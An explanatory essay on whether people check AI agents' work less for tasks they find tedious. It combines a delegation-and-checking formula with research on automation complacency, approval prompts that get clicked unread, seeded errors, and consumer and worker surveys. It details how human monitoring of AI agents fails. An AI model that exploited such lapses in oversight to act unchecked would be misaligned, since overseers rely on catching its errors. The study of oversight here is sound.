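# Does Human Oversight Erode First Where Tasks Feel Like Chores?

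## What the question asks and how it can be answered

Human oversight of AI means that people examine what an AI system has produced, or is about to do, and can correct or stop it. Governments and companies rely on it as a safeguard. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which applies in stages from 2 December 2027, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. But oversight takes time and attention, and people don't give the same amount of either to everything machines do for them. They gladly hand over some tasks and barely look at the results, but keep others, or rework the machine's output, because those tasks are part of their identity.

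An invented but ordinary day can include both a task that feels like a chore and one that doesn't. A sales manager comes back from a trade fair and forwards her receipts to her employer's expenses agent. An AI agent is a program that carries out a series of steps on its own, and this one sorts the receipts, fills in the claim and submits it. She never opens the claim. That evening she has a chatbot draft the speech for her sister's wedding, reads the draft twice, cuts the jokes and rewrites most of the rest.

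Both halves of her day have real counterparts. Oracle's *What does Expenses Agent mean in practice for employees?* describes software that creates expense items, prompts the employee only about missing or out-of-policy details, and then submits on a schedule. Zola's *2026 Wedding Trends*, a survey of more than 11,500 couples marrying in 2026, found that 54% used AI somewhere in their planning, largely for etiquette questions, to-do lists and emails. Yet 63% said AI has no place in writing vows, and a minority, 44%, said the same of speeches. The published questions are about where couples use AI, so they don't show how closely couples read what it writes.

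The claim, generalised from the sales manager, is that people hand over chores first, so human checking disappears from chores first. A chore is a task that a person does only for its result and would gladly be rid of. An identity task is one by which people show themselves or others what kind of person they are. Consumer researchers have found in experiments that people resist automating identity tasks.

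### Two steps and a formula

The word "so" in that claim skips a step. Delegation, or handover, means letting a machine do all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. Checking means that a person examines a machine's output or action before relying on it or letting it stand. Drudgery may well raise delegation, but whether it also lowers the checking of delegated work is a separate question that needs its own evidence. A shop owner who hates invoices can delegate them all and still read each one before it goes out, because a wrong total costs her money. A novelist may let a machine write one paragraph in fifty and never reread that one. Survey designers have begun to measure such things separately. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, a 2026 survey of workers, has one set of items on how pointless a task feels and others on how much people want it automated and how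 much human involvement it would still need.

A short formula joins the two steps:

U = D × (1 − c)

D is the share of tasks of a given kind that people delegate to a machine, c is the share of those delegated tasks that they effectively check, and U = D × (1 − c) is the share of all tasks of that kind that a machine does without effective human checking. In an invented example, people delegate 80% of invoices and effectively check 30% of those, so U is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. They delegate 40% of speeches and effectively check 80% of those, so U is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. U is seven times as high for invoices because people delegate them twice as often and are 3.5 times as likely to leave the delegated ones without an effective check.

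The claim could therefore come true without anyone growing careless. If people checked invoices as carefully as speeches, with c at 0.8 for both, U for invoices would be 0.16, still double the figure for speeches, because machines do more of the invoices.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) builds the same split into a formal model of a worker's choices. The worker's cost is

(1 − d) × C_w + d × [C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × C_w]

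Here d is 0 for a worker who does the task and 1 for a worker who delegates it. C_w is the cost of doing the task oneself, C_a is the cost of using the AI, and C_v(s) is the cost of a check of depth s. p_a is the chance that the AI is right, and φ(s) is the chance that the check catches an error. C_w appears again at the end because a worker who finds an error has to redo the task.

If C_w includes tedium, a worker who delegates escapes that tedium unless a check turns up a mistake. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the check catches 80% of errors (again, invented figures), that happens in 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%, of cases. So in this model, the tedium of a task strongly encourages delegation but only weakly discourages checking, because finding a mistake means having to do the task after all. The effect on checking is weaker still if the worker can send the task back to the AI. The burden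 of the check itself affects checking directly, and it need not match how much people dislike the task.

### What counts as a check

A check is effective if it would catch a serious error. The catch rate (c in the formula) measures this as the share of serious errors that the person checking notices and stops. It can be much lower than the share of outputs that somebody looks at. If the shop owner opens 60% of her invoices and would spot half of the serious errors in those she opens, c is 0.3.

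An approval click doesn't prove that anyone checked the work. Many agents use approval prompts, which request permission for the next action, and a person can answer these without reading them. Microsoft says its Expense Agent typically leaves employees only to review and confirm. Some will read the lines before confirming and some won't, but their company's records will look the same either way. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a 2026 survey of AI agents, adds that the point at which a person steps in limits what the person can catch. It gives the example of a user who approves a high-level plan and so cannot catch a low-level error in how the agent carries it out. The survey recommends measuring detection and the quality of intervention rather than counting approval buttons.

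*Meaningful human involvement*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, describes the same problem. It gives the case of a recruiting manager whose software marks job candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice studies the green candidates, glances at the red ones and rejects them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a human clicked to make them. The same manager, in the same job, gave the green candidates a real review, so assigning one value of c to a whole occupation could be misleading.

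Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how often people check a coding agent's work but still miss its errors. They had 36 people complete short programming tasks with an agent and planted errors in some of its work. Some were silent defects, which cause no visible failure and can be found only by really examining the work. In one task, the agent had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not necessarily reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of 71 cases with a silent defect, but found and fixed the defect in only 28. When they missed it, they were mostly still confident. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes, so the result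 may understate how carefully people check work that matters to them. It still shows why the researchers distinguish perceived oversight (how careful people think they were), behavioural oversight (what they visibly did) and effective oversight (whether they dealt with the defect).

Outside a laboratory, employers can estimate c in a similar way by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, in a stream of work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends this method for testing whether the people who oversee agents still notice mistakes.

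Checking is also only one part of oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which draws on interviews with software developers, distinguishes setting limits before an agent starts, planning with it, watching it work and reviewing the result. Limits set in advance can prevent harm even if nobody examines the output, so a person may keep some control when c is low.

### When skipping the check is sensible

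Suppose that one expense claim in 200 contains an error, that an error costs the sales manager £40, and that a careful check catches 80% of errors. Each check then saves her £40 × 0.8 ÷ 200, or 16 pence on average. If a check takes three minutes and she values her time at £20 an hour, it costs her £1, so she is right to skip it. Checking a £20,000 supplier payment may be just as boring, but with the same error rate, catch rate and time, it would save £80 on average if an error lost the whole payment. The numbers are invented, but they show that a fall in c need not be a failure.

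The weakness in this calculation is that the error rate could change, for example after a software update or with a new kind of receipt, and someone who has stopped checking would not find out.

A machine may also do the checking. Accounting Today's *Ramp releases AI agents for expense approvals, analytics* describes agents on the employer's side that approve low-risk expenses on their own and flag suspicious receipts. With such software at both ends, an expense claim can pass from receipt to reimbursement without a person reading it. Under U, that claim counts as unchecked by a person, but it may be safer than before. In a trial that Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports, an automated check blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while human testers stopped 13.6%. Because U measures the loss of human checking, estimating harm also requires the error rate, the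 harm each error does and how many errors the machine checks catch.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that human work in these arrangements shifts to deciding beforehand which actions need confirmation, and to validating the result and repairing any damage afterwards. It recommends that people focus on actions that are consequential, hard to reverse or uncertain, or that affect others.

### Monitoring as a job for humans

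Psychologists studied people who supervise machines long before there were AI agents. They use the term "automation complacency" for the decline in monitoring that follows when a machine is usually right. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones, which still depend on their attention, compete for it with the automated one.

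A drop in monitoring is not always complacency, though. Checking less than before is easy to confuse with checking too little unless there is an optimum to compare against. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how often the operator of a flight simulation should look at an automated task, and compares real behaviour with that optimum. People with highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they grew more efficient over time, which we would not expect if they were becoming complacent.

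The classic statement of the wider problem is psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses chemical plants and other process industries. It points out that automating a task leaves a human to monitor it, which people do poorly. Even highly motivated people cannot pay useful attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens, and they will not monitor a system well once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them write down the readings does not solve this, because people can record numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic alarms help, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Skills also fade with disuse, so the person who must step in when something unusual happens is out of practice.

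Bainbridge also foresaw that if a machine were made to fail more often to keep its operators alert, they would stop trusting it. Seeded errors carry some of the same risk if checkers mistake them for the machine's own.

Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents, whose users may face a long run of approval prompts and stop paying attention. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Their paper is a position paper and draws partly on developers' own accounts, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular rate of decline.

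### Three rival explanations

Suppose it turns out that people do check chores less. At least three explanations would fit, and each would lead to a different forecast.

The drudgery hypothesis is the original claim taken at face value. People who do not care about a task do not care to look at the output either, so c falls because the task is a chore. On this view, an employer who wants better checking should give the job to someone who cares about the work.

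According to the stakes-and-trust hypothesis, drudgery is only correlated with the real causes of weaker oversight. Many chores are repetitive, which makes them easier for machines to get right, and mistakes in them often take little effort to fix. On this view, people check less because errors are rare or harmless, or because they have come to trust the machine. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." But the causes are hard to separate, since participants in the same interviews said their checking depended on the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI, as well as their interest in the task.

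The third possibility is that checking is itself a chore. Someone may love writing software but get no pleasure from reading 800 lines that an agent wrote. Bainbridge called the monitor's job "very boring but very responsible", and Mitchell and colleagues quote a developer who finds reviewing agents' work "stultifying". If this is right, checking will lapse even in work people love, once they delegate enough of it.

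The sales manager's example cannot settle the question, because her two tasks differ in several ways. The expense claim is tedious, but a mistake in it would also do little harm, and someone in accounts may check it later. The speech is personal, and she has to read it aloud, so she would notice a bad line even if she cared little for speeches. Other cases distinguish the possible causes better. A tax return is tedious, but mistakes in it can be expensive, so the drudgery hypothesis predicts that people will skim it and the stakes-and-trust hypothesis predicts that they will read it. If a programmer loves the work and the agent has made few mistakes for months, the drudgery hypothesis predicts continued care, while the other two predict a decline. Those two make different predictions when the stakes are high and the agent still errs often, because only the tedium of checking would then give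 the programmer a reason to stop. The cleanest test would give people machine output for a task they hate and a task they love, with the same error rate, consequences of error and effort needed to check, and plant the same number of errors in both.

People who dislike checking can also take the task back. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. This is a single anecdote, but in the formula those operators lowered D and did not change c. A person who is attached to the work may respond to dull monitoring this way, while someone who never wanted the work would just stop checking.

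## How to tell a chore from a task people identify with

The sales manager's expense claim and wedding speech are easy to classify, but many tasks aren't. Someone who loves baking may find kneading dull, and a keen cyclist may care only about arriving on time when riding to work. Consumer research on identity and automation helps with such cases because it offers an explanation of why people hold on to some tasks that applies to parts of an activity as well as to the whole.

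### Skill, credit and self-image

Leung, Paolacci and Puntoni (2018), in *Man Versus Machine*, start from the idea that an activity such as baking gives people both bread and, if the loaf is good, evidence that they really are bakers. They take this from the theory of self-signalling, which holds that people value learning from their own actions what kind of person they are, whatever the actions produce.

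The loaf counts as evidence only if the baker can credit it to her own skill or effort. This internal attribution requires her to have felt in control of the process. The task also has to be hard enough that not everyone could do it, or success would be weak evidence of her ability. A bread machine controls the temperature and the timing, so its loaf can be excellent without being evidence of her skill. People who don't think of themselves as bakers lose nothing by this. Leung and colleagues therefore predict that the more strongly people identify with an activity, the more they will resist a machine that supplies the skill in it.

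They predict that a baker will accept help with a step that doesn't separate good bakers from bad ones, and that even an enthusiast will accept a machine on days when she only wants the result, so they don't predict a general dislike of machines.

### Who turns the machine down

Leung and colleagues tested this in six studies, only the first of which looked at something people had really bought. The researchers asked 2,431 Americans about their hobbies, including how far they agreed with statements such as "I am really into driving". Two to six months later they surveyed 150 of them who had chosen their own car, bought it new and knew how to drive a manual. Most (77%) owned an automatic, but each extra point on the seven-point identity scale raised the odds of owning a manual by about a third (b = .29 in a logistic regression). The estimate hardly changed when the researchers controlled for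 skill with a clutch and beliefs about which gearbox works better, so people who identified strongly with driving were not choosing manuals just because they found them easy to use. But this is a correlation in a small sample, and with those controls it is only just statistically significant (p = .044).

An experiment with 338 Dutch students gives better evidence that identity is a cause. Half of them spent five minutes writing about what Dutch cycling culture meant to them, and the other half wrote about flowers. All then imagined buying a bicycle and could add a free battery that assists pedalling. Most students in both groups took the battery, but the share was lower among those who had written about cycling (66%) than among those who had written about flowers (78%). The topics were assigned at random, so differences in experience can't easily explain the gap.

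The bread study tested whether people object to automation as such or only to losing the skilled part. Half of the 406 participants imagined being keen amateur bakers, and everyone said how willing they would be to borrow a machine from a neighbour, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely). For a machine that bakes the whole loaf, the imagined bakers averaged 0.12 and the others 1.52. For a machine that only kneads the dough, the averages were 1.08 and 1.25, a difference well within chance. (The paper's summary table gives 403 participants and its text 406. The reported tests have 402 degrees of freedom across four groups, which fits 406.)

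Leung and colleagues describe mixing dough as something virtually anybody can do. Yet people in a pretest rated the skill in it at 4.44 out of 7, not far below the 5.06 they gave baking bread. The imagined bakers may have tolerated the kneading machine because they could still follow their own recipe and do the baking, rather than because kneading takes no skill. If so, anyone judging a task should consider both the step the machine takes over and the work it leaves for people.

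People who identify with an activity usually enjoy it and are good at it, so either of those could be the real reason they avoid automating it. The fishing study tried to separate these causes. Its 305 participants imagined a fishing trip and chose between an ordinary rod and one that sets the hook by itself. One group also read that fishing was an important part of who they were, even though they weren't particularly good at it. In that group 45% chose the automatic rod, compared with 61% of the others, although participants on the whole expected it to catch more fish. The researchers then estimated how much of the gap each of several possible causes explained. The estimate for the wish to take credit was −.30 (95% confidence interval −.60 to −.10). Differences in skill and in the expected catch had smaller and unclear effects.

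Leung and colleagues conclude that the wish for credit explains the resistance and that enjoyment does not. Their evidence that credit matters is stronger than their evidence that enjoyment doesn't. The estimate for enjoyment was −.32, slightly larger than the one for credit, and its interval (−.72 to .02) barely included zero. A larger study might well find that both matter.

The same person can also want different things on different days. In another experiment, 200 people imagined being serious cyclists, half buying a bicycle for weekend excursions and half for commuting through city traffic. The free battery appealed to 57% of the weekend riders and 80% of the commuters. (The summary table lists 406 participants, but the text gives 200, which fits the reported chi-squared statistic of 12.94. With 406 people, the same percentages would give a figure about twice as large.) The researchers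 argue that the pleasure of cycling doesn't change much between the two situations, but that is debatable, since few people would enjoy riding ten miles in congested traffic. The commuters had also read that they wanted to get to work quickly. The experiment therefore shows that the occasion matters, but the reason is less clear.

In the last study, 402 business students rated an advertisement for kitchen equipment. Some saw an ordinary set of pans and utensils. Others saw an automatic cooking machine, described either as completing the whole process at the touch of a button or as letting users set the time, temperature and speed themselves and recreate family recipes. Each extra point of identification with cooking raised liking for the pans by 0.18 and lowered liking for the push-button machine by 0.33. For the machine that users could control, identification made no reliable difference.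 The preference for the pans over the push-button machine became reliable at an identification score of 3.69 out of 7, just above the students' average of 3.61, so it was not limited to enthusiasts.

Most of this evidence comes from imagined situations, and in three of the six studies participants had to imagine the identity too. Someone told to imagine being a proud baker can guess how such a person would feel about a bread machine. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that scenarios may capture people's theories about behaviour instead of their behaviour. The car study avoids this problem, and a follow-up partly avoids it by measuring how strongly 120 people actually identified with cycling. Those who identified more strongly wanted the free battery less (r = −.20). The correlation is modest, and identity leaves most of the variation in such choices unexplained.

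### Meaning without identity

People may also want to keep a task they don't identify with. *Meaning of Manual Labor Impedes Consumer Adoption of Autonomous Products* (De Bellis, Johar and Poletti, 2023) examines the meaning people find in doing things with their hands. Its full scale has six questions: two about purpose (for example, "To what extent are manual tasks full of purpose?"), two about significance, and two about coherence, such as whether manual tasks make sense.

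405 Americans rated how much five household jobs defined who they were. Cooking scored highest, but averaged only 3.95 out of 7. Washing dishes averaged 3.04, laundry 3.02, vacuuming 2.85 and mowing the lawn 2.25. If identity were the only reason to keep a task, the average person would have little reason to keep any of these.

The same participants recalled a manual task that either had or had not been meaningful to them, which raised or lowered the meaning they saw in manual work generally. They then read about machines for cooking and washing up. Those who had recalled a meaningful task rated machines that did the entire job lower, at 4.49 out of 7, against 4.99 for the others. The pattern was similar for both tasks, even though people identify more with cooking.

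The difference disappeared when the machine did only part of the job. De Bellis and colleagues call a product automated if it performs some steps and a person does the rest, like an ordinary dishwasher that somebody has to load and empty. An autonomous product does everything, like their imaginary dishwasher that also cleared the table and put the plates away. Finding meaning in manual work lowered the appeal of autonomous products but not of automated ones. This fits the bread study, where the imagined bakers did not object to a machine that left them the rest of the baking.

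Another experiment, with 728 people, showed the same pattern for vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers. People who had recalled a meaningful manual task rated a fully autonomous device at 5.01, compared with 5.56 among people who had recalled a meaningless one. The differences for partly autonomous and ordinary devices were too small to be reliable. Even the people who had recalled a meaningful task liked the fully autonomous device much more than the ordinary one, which they rated at 3.84.

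The effects are small outside experiments too. De Bellis and colleagues asked 1,004 Swiss residents to rate autonomous and conventional versions of four kinds of product, knowing that three of them would win a product they had rated highly. People who found manual tasks more meaningful leaned towards the conventional versions, but this explained only about 1% of the variation in preferences. They also surveyed more than 8,000 customers of a cooking machine, who scored 4.29 on the meaning of manual tasks, compared with 4.69 in the general population. People who find less meaning in manual work may be more likely to buy the machine, or owning one may make cooking feel less meaningful.

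De Bellis and colleagues had 698 people divide 100 points between manual and cognitive tasks according to how much meaning each gave them. About two weeks later, these people chose between a robot vacuum cleaner and an ordinary one. For every ten extra points a person had given to manual tasks, they were almost five percentage points less likely to choose the robot. When the robot's description added that it left time for "more meaningful tasks and pursuits than cleaning", the way people had divided their points no longer made a difference to their choice. The robot and the cleaning were the same in both cases, so a change in advertising alone can make a forecast of what people will hand over wrong.

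### How to rate a task

Anyone rating cooking should therefore first divide it into sub-tasks that a machine could take over, such as choosing the dish or chopping the vegetables. The cook rates how much she identifies with cooking only once, because this is fairly stable. She then rates each sub-task from 1 to 7 for each kind of occasion.

| What to rate | Wording in the research | Source | Adapted wording |
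|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | "Cooking defines a central part of who I am" | Leung and colleagues | Unchanged |
| Wish for credit | Importance of being able to "take credit for the fish I caught" | Leung and colleagues | It matters to me that I can take credit for the seasoning |
| Meaning | "To what extent are manual tasks full of purpose?" | De Bellis and colleagues | Washing up feels full of purpose |
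| Skill | "I know how to fish well" | Leung and colleagues | I know how to season food well |
| Enjoyment | Which of two fishing rods would be more enjoyable to use | Leung and colleagues | I would enjoy this more without the machine |
| Gladness to be rid of it | None | New | I would be glad if I never had to do this |

The last item is needed because a task can score low on identity without being a chore. A chore should score low on credit and meaning, since the person wants only the result, and high on gladness to be rid of it. An identity task should score high on identity and credit and low on gladness to be rid of it. We can count 5 or more as high and 3 or less as low, but these cutoffs are chosen for convenience and aren't based on an experiment. Some tasks will fit neither category.

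The table includes skill and enjoyment so that raters don't mistake them for identity, but neither decides the category. The mistake is easy to make. Even the driving scale that Leung and colleagues used includes the statement "Driving is one of my favorite hobbies", which someone could agree with purely because driving is fun. The survey *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* measures how pointless a task feels, which is another separate question, since plenty of tedious jobs have an obvious point.

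Suppose a cook scores 5 on identity. On Tuesday she makes dinner for her children after work, and on Saturday she has six friends over.

| Sub-task | Tuesday: credit | Tuesday: glad to be rid of it | Saturday: credit | Saturday: glad to be rid of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the dish | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Chopping vegetables | 1 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Seasoning and tasting | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Washing up | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

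Choosing the dish is a chore on Tuesday, when she cooks for the family, but a task she identifies with on Saturday, when friends are coming. She might let an app plan the family's meals but ignore it when she cooks for friends. Chopping is a chore on both days, and she would welcome a food processor even for her most ambitious dinner. A single score for "cooking" would hide these differences between steps and between occasions.

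On Tuesday, a woman has only four plates and a pan to wash. She finds it a calm end to the evening and doesn't want to give it up. Some of the people de Bellis and colleagues interviewed similarly used manual tasks to get away from heavy thoughts. By Saturday night the sink is full, and the same woman would gladly leave the washing up to anyone. She gets no credit for it on either day.

Another parent might score these the other way round, with Tuesday's dinner mattering most. People may find cooking from scratch meaningful because of the people they cook for, according to an article in The Conversation about the research on manual labour. Nostalgia can also be a reason, and *Overcoming the negative role of nostalgia in consumer reactions to automated products* examines it in six experiments. Someone who makes her grandmother's soup by hand may do it out of nostalgia and care little about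 being a good cook.

Companies can't always ask such questions. The American Marketing Association's summary of the manual-labour research suggests that they look at behaviour instead, such as whether somebody washes dishes by hand or prefers a manual gearbox. These signs may help a company choose whom to advertise to, but they are too coarse to show which part of their work someone would hand over on a given day.

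### From choosing a machine to checking it

These experiments measured D, the share of tasks that people delegate, only indirectly, through choices of products, and none of them measured checking. Their results still give a rough idea of how much identity could matter through D alone. In the three experiments that offered a straightforward choice, the group with the weaker identity motive accepted the machine 1.2 to 1.4 times as often as the other group (78% against 66%, 61% against 45%, and 80% against 57%). If both groups then checked the machine's work equally well, the share of tasks done without effective human checking would differ by the same factor. The difference between whole activities may be larger, because the experiments varied people's motives within a single activity. But a very large gap in unchecked work, like the sevenfold one in the invented example of invoices and speeches,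 would probably require a difference in checking as well.

Identifying with a task could plausibly lead people to check a machine's work better. In the cooking study, people who identified with cooking had no particular objection to a machine whose settings they could control. If such people generally choose tools that keep them involved, they will be in a better position to notice mistakes. They may also rework what a machine produces until they can call it their own. But people can change something to suit their taste without looking for errors. The Saturday cook might adjust every spice in a recipe from an app and fail to notice that the sauce contains nuts, which one of her guests can't eat.

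In *Examining post-purchase consumer responses to product automation*, Smith, Rose and colleagues (2022) studied psychological ownership, the feeling that a thing is "mine", among people who already owned vacuum cleaners. They counted words such as "my" and "mine" in Amazon reviews and found fewer in reviews of robots than in reviews of upright models, after allowing for brand and review length. They also surveyed 600 owners of robot and ordinary vacuum cleaners. Robot owners felt less ownership than owners of ordinary models if they cared a lot about a clean home and little about new technology, and more if they had the opposite priorities.

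Owners in the survey who felt that the machine was theirs also reported looking after it better, for instance by emptying the bin and cleaning the brushes more often. This matters for oversight because maintenance, though it isn't checking, brings a person into regular contact with the machine. People who care most about a task might therefore pay less attention to the machine that does it, while people who like gadgets might pay more, which would be the reverse of what the drudgery hypothesis predicts. This is only a hint, because the survey is correlational and measured identification with the task by asking how important it was to have a clean home, and a person can care a great deal about clean floors and still hate vacuuming.

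Looking after a household robot can also differ from the chore it replaced. For *Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation*, Schneiders, Kanstrup and colleagues (2021) interviewed owners of robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers in 24 Danish households, partly to learn how they step in when a robot breaks down. They also describe an earlier study in which a researcher recorded life with her own robot mower. She did less manual gardening but more work of the kind engineers and electricians do. How someone feels about mowing may therefore not predict how they feel about looking after the mower. Many of the Danish owners came from Facebook groups for robot enthusiasts, so they probably give their machines more attention than most people would.

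Anyone who uses the ratings to think about oversight should rate checking as a separate sub-task. A cook who would gladly never plan another weekday dinner might not mind reading through a list of meals that an app has planned, or she might find the list duller than the planning and approve it unread.

Household robots are also easier to supervise than many AI systems, since an owner can usually see a strip of uncut grass or a robot stopped under the sofa. Researchers could still use them to measure directly whether people check a robot's work. For *Domestic Robot Ecology* (2010), Sung, Grinter and Christensen gave robot vacuum cleaners to 30 households and made 149 home visits over six months. On similar visits, a researcher could ask people how they feel about vacuuming, put a little dirt where the robot won't reach it, and come back later to see who has noticed.

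## Which tasks people hand to AI, and how much checking they say it needs

The experiments with bread machines and bicycles used people's product choices to measure which tasks they would hand over. In several surveys since 2025, people have answered questions about AI directly, and some of these surveys also covered how much a person would still need to be involved. Those answers are opinions about oversight rather than records of it, but they give a first hint of whether people expect to check chores less.

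### Tasks that workers find pointless

Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, asked the same people both questions about the same tasks. They took the tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks in each occupation, and kept those that people do on a computer and that an AI agent could plausibly take on. The 202 American workers in the study rated only tasks they knew well from their own occupations, about three each, which gave 620 ratings of 171 tasks.

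The researchers measured how pointless a task felt using five statements adapted from the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs". Workers rated how far they agreed that the task felt pointless, that nothing important would change if they stopped doing it, that it did nothing for their organisation's goals, that they would be embarrassed to explain it to an outsider, and that they did it only for bureaucracy or appearances. Workers who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, so the researchers combined the five ratings into one score.

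The more pointless workers found a task, the more they wanted AI to do it and the less human involvement they thought it would need. When a task's pointlessness score was one standard deviation higher, desire for automation was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.48), and the estimated need for human involvement was 0.216 points lower on another five-point scale (0.13 to 0.30). The drudgery hypothesis predicts this pattern, as long as people act on what they say.

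Workers also chose between pairs of traits for an agent. For the tasks they found most pointless, they leaned towards agents that were fast, simple, practical, decisive and rule-following. They cared less whether the agent could explain itself or was extremely precise, though they still wanted it to be polite and empathetic. If developers build agents for chores to match these preferences, the work could be harder to check, even for a careful person, because the agents may not explain their reasoning.

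### What a worker thinks a task needs

The question about involvement asked how much the worker would need to collaborate for the AI to complete the task effectively. Collaboration can mean giving instructions, filling in missing facts or making decisions, as well as checking. Someone could say that a monthly report needs almost no collaboration and still read every report before sending it, or say that hiring needs a great deal and then reject every candidate marked red, like the manager in the ICO's example. The answers therefore don't measure c, the share of delegated tasks that people effectively check.

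The pointlessness score mixes drudgery with stakes, because anyone who agrees that nothing important would change if they stopped doing a task is saying that the stakes are low. Workers may think a pointless task needs less involvement because it bores them, or because a mistake in it would hardly matter. The statistical model includes a separate effect for each task, so it essentially compares workers who rated the same task differently, and differences in difficulty between tasks can't explain the result. But the same task can matter more in one workplace than in another.

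Workers can also be wrong about what a task needs. Processing loan applications and preparing legal documents both scored high on pointlessness. One nurse rated ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests as highly purposeful but found less meaning in recording patients' vital signs, although a wrong blood pressure reading could mislead everyone who later relies on the record. Ghia and colleagues point out that tasks that feel pointless may still serve compliance or accountability. They suggest that if people keep overriding an agent on a task they expected to need little involvement, the agent could be faulty. People can only notice this, though, if they still look at the agent's work.

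### Trust counts for more than fulfilment

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, looked beyond paid work. They wrote 45 scenarios covering nine areas of life and had 289 American adults who had used AI before rate one from each area, which gave 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of the task people would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

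| Area of life | Average answer (0 to 4) | One of its five scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | Booking flights and hotels |
| Communication | 2.37 | Scheduling appointments |
| Learning | 2.26 | Making flashcards |
| Household | 2.09 | Finding recipes |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | Cancelling unused subscriptions |
| Workplace | 1.96 | Preparing expense claims |
| Physical health | 1.95 | Keeping track of medication |
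| Creative work | 1.93 | Writing stories or articles |
| Mental health | 1.51 | Keeping a journal |

Practical arrangements rank near the top for how much people would hand to AI on average, and creative work and emotional life rank near the bottom. But each average combines different kinds of tasks. Expense claims, the sales manager's chore, belong to an area with a fairly low average that also includes hiring and applying for jobs. Each scenario received fewer than 60 ratings on average, so the researchers didn't try to compare individual tasks. People disagreed about personal finance, with 17.0% of answers in favor of the AI doing everything and 18.7% in favor of it doing nothing.

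Wheeler and colleagues then estimated how much each of several considerations mattered when the others stayed the same. Each extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, raised people's desire for automation by 0.473 points, while each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling lowered it by 0.077. Someone who was extremely worried would want only about 0.31 points less automation than someone who wasn't worried at all, a smaller difference than a single point of trust makes.

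This comparison probably overstates the importance of trust relative to fulfilment. Asking people how much they trust an AI agent to complete a task is much like asking whether they would let it. The researchers also adjusted for how much people wanted the AI to lead, which is even closer to the wish for automation and may have absorbed part of the effect of fulfilment. Even so, the gap is large, and a second analysis that treated the answers as ordered categories had a similar result. Each additional point of trust roughly tripled the odds of choosing a higher level of automation (odds ratio 3.03), while each additional point of worry about fulfilment cut them by a fifth (0.80).

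The effect of identity was close to zero (b = 0.012, p = .543), but the question was not a good test of the research on identity and automation. It asked how much "the results of this task" affected a person's "long-term well-being or identity". Taking the right dose of a medicine matters a great deal for well-being, but few people think of it as part of who they are. A keen baker might also answer that the results of baking hardly affect her life, because she cares about having made the bread herself.

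The adjustments make the result harder still to interpret. People who identify with writing may worry that automation would take the satisfaction out of it, and may also trust AI less to write in their voice. Both would reduce their wish to automate writing, but the model holds fulfilment and trust constant, so it doesn't count either as an effect of identity. It also compares scenarios within the same area of life, which excludes differences between areas such as creative work and travel. The result does show that this question adds almost nothing once the other answers are known. With a standard error of 0.019, moving from the lowest to the highest answer is unlikely to reduce the wish for automation by more than about 0.1 points.

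The same data may already allow a better test. The survey asked people who had done a task before to rate how they felt about doing it, from very negative to very positive, but the published models leave this rating out.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked people how they would like the AI to do each task. In 48.0% of the usable answers, people wanted it to carry out the task or produce the finished result. They explicitly asked to review, approve, choose or override in only 8.8%. One person, for example, wanted an agent to ask for approval before it confirmed any appointment. Some people no doubt assumed they would look at the result, so the true share who meant to check is probably higher. People who check can still miss problems, as the human testers in the Claude Code trial did with most of the dangerous commands.

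People's answers about collaboration had no clear relation to how much they wanted the AI to do, after controlling for the other factors (b = 0.012, p = .554). Someone can want an agent to do nearly all the work and still expect to be closely involved.

### Why workers want help and where they want control

In the largest survey of this kind, workers who wanted a task automated cited freeing up time for high-value work more often than drudgery. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,500 American workers on 844 tasks in 104 occupations for *Future of Work with AI Agents*. Workers on average favoured automating 46.1% of the tasks. Among the ratings that favoured at least moderate automation, 69.4% cited freeing up time for high-value work, 46.6% cited repetitiveness, 46.6% cited a chance to improve quality and 25.5% cited stress. A worker might therefore hand over even a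 fairly pleasant task to make time for more important work.

Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed, but the correlation was modest (−0.28) and not much stronger than the one with fear of losing their job (−0.22). The survey prompted workers to think about enjoyment and job security just before they rated each task, which may have strengthened both correlations.

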